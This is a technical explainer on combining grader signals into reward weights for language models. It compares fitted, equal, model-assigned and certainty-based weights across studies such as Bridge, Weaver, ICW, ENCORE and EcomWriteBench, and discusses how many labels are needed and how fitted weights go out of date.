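A learning curve shows how performance changes with the number of labels. Maia Polo and colleagues measured one for a simple fit to real human judgments. They used two datasets:

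- BigGen Bench, with 695 prompts across 77 tasks and four responses to each prompt, which people had rated on a five-level scale.
- Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and pick one or call a tie. The experiment used 5,000 of these prompts.

They fitted their models to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels and tested them on a separate fifth of the data. They repeated this with ten random samples and averaged the results over six language models acting as judges.

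One of the methods was a logistic regression on the judge's probabilities for each possible verdict. It consistently beat the judge's unadjusted verdicts on accuracy, log-loss and calibration. Bridge, the method Maia Polo and colleagues developed, did at least as well as the regression throughout and clearly better on BigGen Bench. They think Bridge's built-in assumptions explain this. It treats the ratings as ordered, so on a five-level scale the basic version estimates only five numbers. The regression estimates about 20, which is harder to do well with so few labels.

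These curves are for correcting one judge's score, so they don't show how many labels it takes to weight 20 signals. Another experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues gives a better idea. They grouped 47 properties of responses, such as length and creativity, into 31 variables for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena, then estimated how each variable shifts the judge's verdicts relative to people's. The table shows what share of the effects that were significant in the full data were also significant in a random subset.

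| Share of the data used | Effects found, BigGen Bench | Effects found, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 25% | 23% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 46% |
| 75% | 79% | 69% |

A fit to 10% of the Chatbot Arena sample, nearly 500 comparisons, missed more than nine in ten of the effects that were significant in the full data, and two thirds of the effects it found weren't significant there. The full data are an imperfect standard, because at the 10% significance threshold, a few of the 37 variables could look significant by chance. A few hundred labels can still improve predictions, but identifying which properties matter takes many more.

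Maia Polo and colleagues also tried putting up to 80 labelled examples into the judge's prompt instead of fitting anything. This helped only slightly, and less than using the same labels in Bridge. They tested it on one judge and one data split, and didn't test rewriting the judge's instructions after studying its mistakes, which is how OpenAI used its gold set.

The number of different prompts matters as well as the number of labels. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick a correct answer from 100 attempts at each question. Their labels record whether an answer is correct, rather than which answer people prefer. When they fitted the weights with labels for 1% of the questions instead of all of them, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

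On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, 1% is five questions. Logistic regression fitted to those five picked a correct answer 70.5% of the time, less than the 78.0% from always taking the first attempt. Five questions with 100 attempts each provide 500 labelled answers, but how a grader behaves on five problems is weak evidence of how it behaves on the other 495. Comparing this result with that of weights fitted to the full labels somewhat exaggerates the loss from using fewer labels, because the full-label weights were fitted to the test questions.

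### Which items to label

Some comparisons narrow the weights much more than others. If every signal favours the same response, any sensible weights predict that people will prefer it, so a label confirming this adds little. But when one response is more accurate and the other is much shorter, the person's choice is direct evidence of how to weigh accuracy against length.

A comparison's information about a weight is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability that the current weights assign to one response being preferred and d is the difference between the two responses on that weight's signal. For the same d, a comparison with p at 50% gives about five times as much information as one with p at 95%. The best candidates have large differences on signals that favor opposite responses. Two nearly identical responses are also a close call, but comparing them adds almost no information because d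 is close to zero.

Random sampling finds few examples of rare violations. If 2% of responses contain disallowed content, about 4% of random pairs have it in exactly one response, which is 20 pairs out of 500. Getting 100 such pairs would take about 2,550 random pairs. A classifier can find likely violations more efficiently, or a language model can write them, as OpenAI had one do.

Active selection chooses pairs for people to label in repeated rounds. The developer fits the weights to a first batch of, say, 100 comparisons, then refits them on bootstrap samples of that batch. People label the new pairs on which the refitted rewards disagree most, and the developer fits the weights again.

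People can also rank several responses to a prompt. Zhu and colleagues show that modeling the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently than splitting it into separate pairs, though both approaches find the right weights with enough data.

Choosing pairs by their signals doesn't bias a logistic fit if the weighted sum describes people's choices correctly. In practice the weighted sum is only an approximation, so the fitted weights will suit the selected pairs better than ordinary pairs. Choosing pairs by their labels is worse. If the developer keeps only comparisons on which all annotators agree, people's choices look more predictable than they are and the fitted weights are too large.

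Deliberately labeling more pairs on which the signals conflict also biases the measured agreement with people. Suppose signals conflict in 10% of pairs, and a developer labels 100 conflicting pairs and 100 others. The combined reward agrees with people on 60% of the conflicting pairs and 85% of the others. The plain average is 72.5%, but the right estimate for ordinary pairs weights each group by how common it is, which gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 85% = 82.5%. The developer can make this correction only if they recorded how likely each pair was to be selected. The corrected estimate is also less precise here, with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for 200 random pairs.

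Some labels should always go to random pairs, because choosing pairs based on the signals can't target faults that none of the signals detect.

### How far unlabelled responses can help

Unlabelled responses are nearly free, and the pattern of agreement between graders contains some information about which ones are accurate. Suppose three graders judge whether answers are correct. Half the answers are correct, each grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, and their errors are independent. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of two graders, then

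(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so grader 1's accuracy, a₁, is 90%. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the others. The best weights for yes-or-no verdicts are then ln(a/(1 − a)), or 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that most graders are better than chance.

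Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, extends this to 33 graders that can make different kinds of error on correct and incorrect answers. It needs a few labels to estimate the share of correct answers and to choose the cut-offs that turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Across four benchmarks, Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect selector.

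Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied how many labelled questions they used to estimate the share of correct answers. Accuracy was 84.5% with 1% of the questions labelled and 87.5% with 5%, and labelling every question did not improve it further. Removing graders that nearly always gave the same verdict had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

The assumption of independent errors is a serious weakness. If two graders both mistake long answers for correct ones, they agree more often, which raises their estimated accuracy. If two graders are identical, the formula gives both an accuracy of 100%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used many different models, whose scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03. Graders built by giving one language model different instructions may well share far more errors.

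Weaver's graders all estimate whether an answer is correct, whereas the signals in a combined reward often measure different properties, such as safety and brevity. How often a safety grader agrees with a brevity grader doesn't show how much brevity people would give up for safety. Unlabelled responses can help a developer merge several graders of one property into a single signal, but the weights between properties still have to come from people or from an explicit decision.

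### Dividing 500 labels

Suppose a developer has 20 signals and can collect 500 labels. For each label, one person either marks a response against the list of propositions or compares two responses. Many of the signals overlap, so the developer merges the 20 into eight before fitting. The division below illustrates how to use the formulas above, and no study has tested it.

| Use | Labels | Items | Expected precision |
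|---|---|---|---|
| Improving graders | 100 | 50 responses with suspected violations, 50 random responses | About 4 points on the share of violations caught, if all 50 are real |
| Fitting weights | 250 | 150 random comparisons, 100 with conflicting signals | 0.016 added log-loss with 8 weights, or 0.04 with all 20 |
| Testing | 150 | Random comparisons from other prompts | 3.3 points on agreement near 80% |

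The grader labels come first, because changing a grader's instructions changes its signal. The human comparisons remain valid after such a change, so the developer can recompute the signals and refit the weights without new labels.

The 150 test comparisons are too few to confirm a 3-point lead over equal weights. If the fitted and equal-weight rewards differ on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the lead is 2.6 points. Adding cross-validated results from the 150 random comparisons in the fitting set lowers it to about 1.8 points.

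With only four signals, 100 comparisons would be enough for a similarly good fit, and the other 150 could be used for testing. A developer mainly concerned with rare harmful answers would need to divide the 500 labels very differently, because ruling out a 1% error rate on violations takes 300 of them.

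## Do fitted weights beat equal, hand-set or model-assigned weights?

Fitted weights tend to beat equal weights when there are many judgments per weight, or when the signals differ greatly in quality. With a small gold set and signals that mostly agree, equal weights do about as well and sometimes better. Psychologists and economists found this long before researchers studied it in language models. Recent studies of language models provide limited evidence on the question, because most of them compare equal weights with something other than fitted weights.

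### The older case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares regression with a simpler method that standardises the predictors, gives each one the sign that common sense suggests, and adds them up. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome. The regression figures are estimates for people whose data were not used in the fit.

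| Outcome | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of psychology graduate students at Illinois | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether psychiatric patients had a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 predictors, or nine students per weight. Regression won on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per weight.

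Howard Wainer had made a similar argument in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976). If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, an error in a weight lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by the square of the error. Using 0.5 where the best weight is 0.6 therefore lowers it by only 1 percentage point.

Economists found the same thing when combining forecasts. A plain average repeatedly beat averages with carefully estimated weights, which Stock and Watson (2004) called the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. When the forecasts are about equally good, the ideal weights are close to equal, so there is little to gain from estimating them.

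### Two signals with different weights

Suppose one grader scores correctness and another scores clarity. A response's lead on correctness has a correlation of 0.6 with how strongly people prefer it, and its lead on clarity has a correlation of 0.4. The two leads have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and everything follows a bell curve. With a weight of a on correctness and b on clarity, the total's correlation with people's preference is

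ρ = (0.6a + 0.4b) / √(a² + b² + ab)

and agreement with people is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correctness : clarity | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 70.5% |
| 4 : 1 (best) | 70.9% |
| 2 : 1 | 70.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 69.6% |
| 1 : 2 | 67.7% |
| 0 : 1 | 63.1% |

The best ratio is 4 to 1, but equal weights lose only 1.3 points. Both signals favour the same response in two thirds of pairs, so any positive weights give the same answer there.

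Fitted weights also lose some agreement, because the ratio is estimated with error. With 100 comparisons, this loss averages about 0.4 points, so fitted weights still do better than equal weights. But every extra signal adds another ratio to estimate. Suppose 20 signals together were as informative as these two, and equal weights again lost 1.3 points. By the same approximation, a fit without a penalty would need roughly 560 comparisons to match equal weights. With 200 comparisons, its agreement would be more than 2 points lower than that of equal weights.

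Some methods fall between equal and fully fitted weights. Smith and Wallis found support for the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasts when estimating their weights. In the example, that means weighting each signal by its own correlation with people's preferences, at 0.6 to 0.4, which gives 70.3%. A ridge penalty that pulls the weights towards equality is another compromise, because the data can override it as more judgments come in.

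### When equal weights fail

Dawes's method requires knowing each signal's sign. Suppose the second signal detects a fault, has a correlation of −0.4 with preference, and is uncorrelated with correctness. With equal weights, subtracting it gives 75.0% agreement, close to the best possible 75.6%, while adding it gives only 54.5%.

When signals overlap, a developer relying on common sense can give a weight the wrong sign. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.2 with preference, because longer answers are often better for containing more, and a correlation of 0.7 with the correctness score. People would then prefer the shorter of two equally correct answers, so the best weight on length is negative. In this example, equal positive weights agree with people 64.3% of the time, and the best weights 73.6%. A developer who looked at each signal separately would miss the need for a negative weight,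 but a regression can find it.

Equal weights also do badly when most of the signals are useless. The correctness grader alone gives 70.5% agreement. If a developer adds nine pure-noise signals and weights all ten equally, agreement falls to 56.1%.

With equal weights, the penalty for a rare but serious violation depends on whether the checks are standardised first. If every check is simply worth one point, a tidy heading can offset disallowed content. After standardising, failing a check that 1% of responses fail lowers the score about five times as much as failing one that half of them fail, because results on the rarely failed check vary less. That may suit disallowed content, but an equally rare typo gets the same penalty.

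Such a mistake barely lowers overall agreement. A violation in 1% of responses affects only about 2% of random pairs, so getting half of those wrong lowers agreement by one percentage point. It therefore makes sense to set this kind of weight deliberately, or to test it on pairs chosen for the purpose.

### Criteria matter more than weights in Yuanbao search

Tencent's Yuanbao search engine selects a few documents from which a language model writes an answer. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had language models write a separate list of criteria for each query. Each point that the documents should cover has a weight, and each defect has a deduction. People then judged which document set was better in each of 2,000 pairs, and a grader scored the same sets.

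| Version | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full list of criteria | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one language model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No specific sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| No deductions for defects | 72.8% |
| No criteria, only an overall score | 68.7% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that every component helps, but their evidence for the weights is a gap of 0.3 points, or six pairs out of 2,000. They report no significance test for this gap, and it could easily be due to chance. Even if the two versions disagreed on only 40 pairs, the standard error would be about six pairs.

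The deductions made a difference about 20 times as large. This fits Dawes's view that choosing what to measure, and in which direction it counts, matters more than the exact weights. But the weights came from language models, so the result doesn't show whether weights fitted to the human verdicts would have done better.

### Asking a model which criterion matters more

Yang and colleagues got more out of model-assigned weights. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), turns a language model's pairwise comparisons of criteria into weights in four steps:

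1. Ask about each pair in both orders. If the two answers conflict, count the pair as a draw.
2. Fill in a table of ratios. The more important criterion of each pair gets a fixed ratio α over the other, and a draw gets 1.
3. Check how badly the ratios contradict one another. If the contradictions exceed a threshold, ask the model to reconsider every pair with its earlier answers and reasons in view. Keep the new table only if it is more consistent.
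4. Compute the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the weights. If the ratios are consistent, the weights match them exactly. Otherwise they are a compromise.

Suppose α is 2 and the model ranks criterion A above B, B above C, and A above C. The table is then inconsistent, because the first two comparisons imply that A should have four times the weight of C, but the third gives it only twice the weight. The eigenvector gives weights of 49%, 31% and 20%, so each criterion gets about 1.6 times the weight of the next.

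The model's output doesn't include how much more important one criterion is than another, and that difference can decide which response wins. In the earlier example about the capital of France, a wrong answer that meets two style criteria is compared with a correct one. If correctness ranks above both style criteria and those two rank equally, an α of 2 gives weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the two responses tie. With an α of 3, the correct answer wins by 60% to 40%, but a wrong answer that met four such style criteria would still win.

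The table below compares ICW with equal weights, with weights the model assigns all at once, and with the method from Shen and colleagues that corrects for overlap between criteria but ignores their importance. All four methods used the same criteria and yes-or-no verdicts. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher, with half credit for ties.

| Benchmark | Equal | Direct numbers | Overlap correction | ICW |
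|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 73.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% |

Asking the model directly for numeric weights gained almost nothing. Asking for coarse levels of importance, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, raised the average to 74.5%. The overlap correction achieved nearly two thirds of ICW's gain without any judgment of importance. ICW may benefit from the same effect, since it instructs the model to rank duplicates below specific, unique requirements.

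Some of the differences are small. The ResearchQA percentages are consistent with a set of 169 pairs, in which case ICW's 2.9-point gain is only five pairs. Yang and colleagues also chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, and they don't mention using separate data to do so. This probably helped ICW only a little, because ICW beat the best rival on average over four benchmarks with every α of 2 or more that they tried.

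Ties may explain part of the gain. With a handful of yes-or-no criteria, equal weights often give two responses the same score. Unequal weights can break these ties, and accuracy rises if they break more than half of them correctly. This is useful but less impressive than correcting pairs that equal weights clearly misranked, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

The method also takes many queries. Comparing each pair of 20 criteria in both orders requires 380 queries per prompt, and each round of revision requires 380 more. But the developer can reuse the weights for every response to that prompt.

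### ICW weights in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on WildChat prompts, using the weighted totals as the reward. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each response with a reference answer and a correction removes any advantage from being longer.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
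| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

Yang and colleagues highlight a 40.87% improvement for the smallest model in their conclusion, but that is relative to the model before training. The improvement over equal weights is 4.5 percentage points.

ICW also beat equal weights on the other two benchmarks for all three models. But GPT-4.1 both supplied the ICW weights and judged every benchmark. If its judgments favor the same qualities as its weights, a policy trained with those weights has an advantage with that judge that it might not have with people.

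Another reason for caution is that training used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, and with that grader ICW beat equal weights by only about 1 point on average across the six preference benchmarks. Small differences in agreement may add up during training, and the larger gains may also partly reflect the judge's own priorities. A human evaluation could help to tell these explanations apart, but the experiments didn't include one.

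### Weighting each verdict by its certainty

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to verdicts the grader seems unsure about. They ask the grader to judge each criterion six times, wording the same instructions differently each time. The verdict looks certain if all six answers agree, and is close to a guess if they split three to three.

To turn this into a weight, they use about 2,000 verdicts for which they have the correct answers. The error of each known verdict is the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the correct answer, coded as 0 or 1. For a new verdict, s is the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the majority answer. The weight before normalising is

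(1 + number of known verdicts with an error of at least s) / (1 + number of known verdicts)

Suppose all six versions were right on 1,600 of 2,000 known verdicts. A new unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. A five-to-one verdict has an s of 1/6. Only the other 400 known verdicts have an s at least that high, so the new verdict's weight is 401/2,001, or about 0.20. This technique, called conformal calibration, guarantees that correct verdicts rarely get very low weights, as long as the new verdicts resemble the known ones.

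Pan and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover wrong verdicts. A grader that makes the same mistake under all six wordings gets full weight. The method also ignores how much each criterion matters. In their example, an anxious job applicant asks for advice and people prefer the warmer reply, but the grader wrongly credits the curt one with an empathetic tone. Reducing the weight on tone helps because the grader misjudged it. If the grader had judged tone correctly, the same reduction would have weakened the criterion that people cared about most.

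The method uses six verdicts per criterion, so comparing it with equal weights on a single verdict isn't entirely fair. The middle column below uses equal weights on the majority vote of the six versions. The figures are averages over five preference benchmarks.

| Grader | Equal weights, one verdict | Equal weights, majority vote | Certainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.7% | 72.5% | 77.2% |
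| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Certainty weights still beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 4.8 points, a larger effect than weights had in most of the other studies. This fits Shen and colleagues' formula, in which a signal's best weight falls sharply as its errors grow.

The quality of the criteria mattered much more than the weights. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-written criteria with ones from a language model, accuracy with equal weights fell by 24 to 28 points. Certainty weights recovered only 1.1 to 1.4 of those points.

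In reinforcement learning, using certainty weights instead of equal weights raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 61.9% to 76.5% for Qwen 3 8B and from 30.0% to 48.7% for GLM 4 9B. The results don't include the models' scores before training, so we can't tell whether equal weights helped less than usual or even did harm. They also don't include training with equal weights on the majority vote, which would show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

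### How well do experts choose weights?

A recent study raises doubts about experts' hand-set weights, a natural alternative to fitted ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* examined 60 lists of criteria that human experts had written and weighted, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the study measured whether criteria with more votes also had larger weights.

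In 12 lists, every criterion had the same level of support, so there was no ranking to compare. In the other 48, the average rank correlation between weights and votes was 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 lists, meaning the experts tended to put more weight on criteria that the panel considered less essential.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles that it had invented for each task, such as a cardiologist and a clinical documentation auditor for an audit of emergency heart care. The result therefore measures disagreement between human experts and a language model, but it doesn't establish which was right.

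Ten negative correlations are also no more than chance would produce. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across lists, roughly what sampling error alone would give for lists of about a dozen criteria. If the true correlation were 0.195 in every list, around 12 of the 48 would still be negative. The weak average is more informative than the count of 10, though five votes per criterion are a coarse measure and would weaken any correlation.

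The study also reports how much of the score a response could keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel considered essential. For the lowest-weighted essential criterion in each list, the average was 95%. A list of 20 equally weighted criteria gives the same figure for every criterion. A long additive list is therefore a poor way to score responses when a single failure should be decisive, whoever chooses the weights.

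### Should rules with varied ratings get less weight?

ENCORE, the method from Li and colleagues, sets weights without any labels by looking at how each rule's ratings spread out. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of responses that receive a given rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), so rules with more varied ratings count for less.

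Li and colleagues got the idea after having a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and checking how often each rule alone picked the response that people preferred. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 in two safety datasets. The researchers suggest that a rule with widely scattered ratings picks responses almost at random.

This argument doesn't hold in general, because a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, although it can't distinguish any two responses. On a five-level scale, it gets 2.2 times the weight of a rule that uses all five ratings equally often, even if the second rule ranks every pair correctly.

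A constant rule does no harm, because it adds the same amount to both responses. A rule that flags 1% of responses at random is worse. Its entropy is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an accurate yes-or-no check that half the responses pass, so ENCORE gives the random rule about 38% more weight.

Li and colleagues offer a theorem in support, but it is circular. They define a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones, then argue that fitting would give such a rule a weight near zero. This is reasonable for uninformative rules, whatever their entropy, but it doesn't show that rules with varied ratings are uninformative.

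The correlation may still be real for the ten rules, since they all concern safety and the same model rated them on the same scale. If the ratings vary mainly because the model is uncertain, their entropy measures noise. There is no reason to expect entropy to measure noise for a mixture of safety checks, length and writing quality.

On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, equal weights 85.5% and random weights 84.2%. Based on the benchmark's group sizes, ENCORE's lead over equal weights amounts to 22 of 740 pairs, 17 of them from one group of 136 prompts. With a different underlying language model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%, so some of ENCORE's lead over equal weights may come from an unusually poor result for equal weights.

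Li and colleagues also list OpenAI's rule-based rewards among the methods that use uniform weights. This is a mistake, since OpenAI fitted its weights to synthetic comparisons.

### Why so few studies include a fit

A regression can estimate a weight only if the same signal appears in many comparisons. OpenAI's weights for hard refusals apply to every prompt of that type, and ENCORE's apply to all prompts, so thousands of pairs can help estimate each one. In ICW and Yuanbao search, a weight belongs to a criterion written for one prompt, so judgments about other prompts can't determine it directly. Pan and colleagues' weights can differ even between two responses to the same prompt.

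A developer whose criteria differ for each prompt can still fit weights for types of criteria, such as essential points, optional points and penalties. Xu and colleagues did this roughly by trying several weight ratios between such types on labelled medical answers. Certainty could be another signal in the same regression, which would set its weight from the human judgments.

Of the five studies above, only Li and colleagues' includes weights learned from preference data. They trained a gate like ArmoRM's, which sets the weights separately for each prompt, and it scored 86.0%, half a point above equal weights. They don't report the more obvious comparison with ten global weights fitted by logistic regression. The roughly 70,000 pairs already rated on ten rules were enough to estimate those weights very precisely, and the comparison would have shown whether entropy adds anything that human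 choices don't already provide.

The gains in more direct tests vary widely. OpenAI's fitted weights beat its hand-set ones by only about one F1 point, whereas Liang and colleagues report that fitting raised agreement by 6.4 points on shop texts. *REMOR* (2025), a project that trains a model to write peer reviews, compares human-aligned and uniform weights in training itself.

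## Do the weights still work on new prompts and with new graders?

Fitted weights can beat equal weights on tasks outside the gold set, but by a smaller margin. In a test on shop texts, weights fitted to other tasks gave about a third of the gain from fitting each task separately. Replacing a grader or a reward model is riskier, because each weight is fitted to the scale and errors of one signal.

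Ordinary held-out tests don't reveal either problem. For example, OpenAI's 880 test prompts came from the same process as the prompts used to fit the weights, and the same graders scored both sets.

### How a fit goes out of date

The mix of prompts can change, people can start to want something different from the same prompts, or a signal can change while the prompts and the people stay the same. Each change needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one has happened.

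Suppose 80% of the prompts in a gold set are quick factual questions and 20% are requests for tutorials, and every comparison is between a short answer and a long one. People prefer the short answer for 70% of the quick questions and the long answer for 80% of the tutorial requests. Overall, they prefer the long answer 40% of the time, so logistic regression gives length a weight of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. Then the product attracts new users, and tutorial requests rise to 70% of prompts. Preferences within each type of prompt stay the same, but people now prefer the long answer 65% of the time overall. The old weight still favours the short answer every time, so its agreement with people's choices drops from 60% to 35%.

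The single weight fails because it is a compromise between two types of prompt. Using a separate length weight for each type, −0.85 and 1.39, would give 72% agreement on the old mix and 77% on the new one.

New prompts can also bring faults that the gold set never contained. Suppose a developer fits the weights in the refusal example on homework questions, where no response has disallowed content. The comparisons leave the weight on disallowed content undetermined, and a ridge penalty sets it to zero. If the chatbot then opens to the public, the harmful answer scores 1.95 and the ideal refusal 0.15. Held-out homework questions would have given no warning. (Training a policy also changes the responses, even if the prompts stay the same.)

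In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found a signal of this kind in reviews of machine-learning papers. A language model had already assessed ten aspects of each paper, and their method selected which of these a human reviewer should assess too. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the method never selected it. The researchers recommend that organisers decide in advance to have people always check such aspects. The equivalent for a combined reward is to set the weight on a rare but serious violation by hand.

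A change in what people want is harder to spot because the prompts and signals can look the same as before. Suppose people preferred the response that ends with a follow-up question in 300 of 400 comparisons, which gives a weight of 1.10. A year later, they find the habit tiresome and prefer that response in only 18 of 40 new comparisons. The new labels alone give a weight of −0.20, but pooling all 440 gives 0.96 because the old labels outnumber the new ones ten to one.

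The weights can also fail when people and prompts stay the same. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, the other weights count half as much relative to it. In the refusal example, with the old grader weights of −1 and −3, the harmful answer then scores 1.10 and the ideal refusal 0.29. Doubling those weights, or halving the reward model's scores, restores the original order.

### EcomWriteBench and its 69 tasks

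The shop texts in EcomWriteBench show how far weights carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Liang and colleagues divided the work into 69 tasks in 13 categories, such as customer service and food-delivery recommendations. Each task uses about 15 of the 37 abilities on average. Three language models score most abilities from 0 to 10, and the signal is the average of their scores. Code checks a few others, such as whether the output is valid JSON.

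The main experiments keep only the 18,780 comparisons on which the retail annotators were unanimous, an average of 272 per task.

Liang and colleagues fit the weights at three levels, each time with every weight at or above zero:

- Global: minimise Σ [1 − w·Δ]₊² over all comparisons.
- Category: minimise Σ [1 − w·Δ]₊² + λ‖w − w_global‖² over the category's comparisons.
- Task: minimise Σ [1 − w·Δ]₊² + μ‖w − w_category‖² over the task's comparisons.

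Here Δ lists the preferred response's lead on each ability, divided by the typical spread of such leads. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero, so the loss is the square of OpenAI's hinge loss. The penalties λ and μ shrink each set of weights towards the set one level above it.

A case with a single ability shows how strong this pull is. Suppose one response always leads by 1, and people prefer that response in 80% of a task's n comparisons. If the category's weight is v, the task's weight is

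(0.6n + μv) / (n + μ)

The penalty therefore works like μ extra comparisons that support the category's weight. If v = 0.2 and μ = 3, the task's weight is 0.2 with no comparisons, 0.51 with ten and 0.59 with 200.

The table compares agreement on new prompts from known tasks with agreement on unseen tasks. For the second column, Liang and colleagues left out all the comparisons from one task and fitted the weights on the others, doing this for each of 68 tasks. They excluded the 69th because it is the only one in its category.

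| Weights | New prompts, known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.52% | 82.59% |
| Global | 85.15% | 84.64% |
| Category | 87.09% | 84.84% |
| Task | 88.96% | not possible |

On unseen tasks, global weights beat equal weights by 2.05 points (95% interval 1.16 to 2.95). This is most of their 2.63-point gain on known tasks, but about a third of the 6.44-point gain from task weights.

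Category weights lose more, with their advantage over equal weights falling from 4.57 points on known tasks to about 2.2 on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, any advantage they have over global weights could be due to chance. Much of their success on known tasks therefore seems to come from having comparisons for the task itself rather than for other tasks in its category.

The weights suggest that people look for different things in different tasks. Formatting abilities have 42% of the total weight for food-delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display. For customer service, abilities related to content and the user's intent have a similar share. Some of these estimates are imprecise. Style has 56% of the weight for repurchase reminders, with a 95% interval of 13% to 64%.

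### How many comparisons does a new task need?

Liang and colleagues also repeated the fit with only part of each task's data. The last row of the table shows the results with all the fitting data. Its number of comparisons and its figure for separate fits are approximate because they are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Comparisons per task | Global weights | Each task fitted separately | Task weights with shrinkage |
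|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.45% | 78.45% | 84.04% |
| 21 | 84.50% | 80.41% | 85.36% |
| 52 | 85.11% | 84.00% | 86.62% |
| 105 | 85.06% | 85.99% | 87.26% |
| about 218 | 85.15% | about 88.6% | 88.96% |

Fitting each task separately does worse than equal weights, which score 82.52%, when there are 21 comparisons or fewer, but better when there are 52 (between three and four per ability). These comparisons are all unanimous, so noisier judgments would probably raise the number needed to beat equal weights.

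With only 11 comparisons, shrinkage turns a loss of 4 points against equal weights into a gain of 1.5. A new task might gain more if it joined a well-labelled collection, because in this experiment all the other tasks had few labels too.

With all the data, the best setting has no shrinkage towards the global weights and a μ of 0.03, which counts for as little as 0.03 of a comparison. This small amount of shrinkage still adds about 0.4 points, probably because some abilities' scores barely vary within a task. Of the 1,069 task-ability pairs, 81 have no comparison in which the scores differ by more than half a point. When the data don't determine a weight, even a tiny penalty sets it to the category's value.

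### What EcomWriteBench leaves untested

The unanimous comparisons make the agreement figures look high. Liang and colleagues also tested the same weights on 39,321 comparisons where at least a majority favoured one response. Agreement was 77.31% with task weights and 72.71% with equal weights. This larger set includes the unanimous comparisons, which implies that task weights matched the majority on only about 67% of the others, and equal weights on about 64%.

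Leaving disputed comparisons out of the fit lowered the score only slightly. On the larger set, global weights fitted to unanimous comparisons scored 75.11%, while those fitted to majority verdicts scored 75.23%.

As with ICW, ties may slightly exaggerate the gains, because Liang and colleagues count each tie as a wrong answer and equal weights tend to produce more ties. They don't report how many ties there were.

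The test on unseen tasks is also easier than a new task would be, because it hides the task's human comparisons but uses a list of abilities drawn from all 69 tasks. A new task might depend on something that none of the 37 abilities measures. The comparisons appear to come from only seven models, and the folds split the data by prompt, not by model. The weights may therefore partly reflect which of those seven models people liked, yet the benchmark uses them to rank 15 model configurations.

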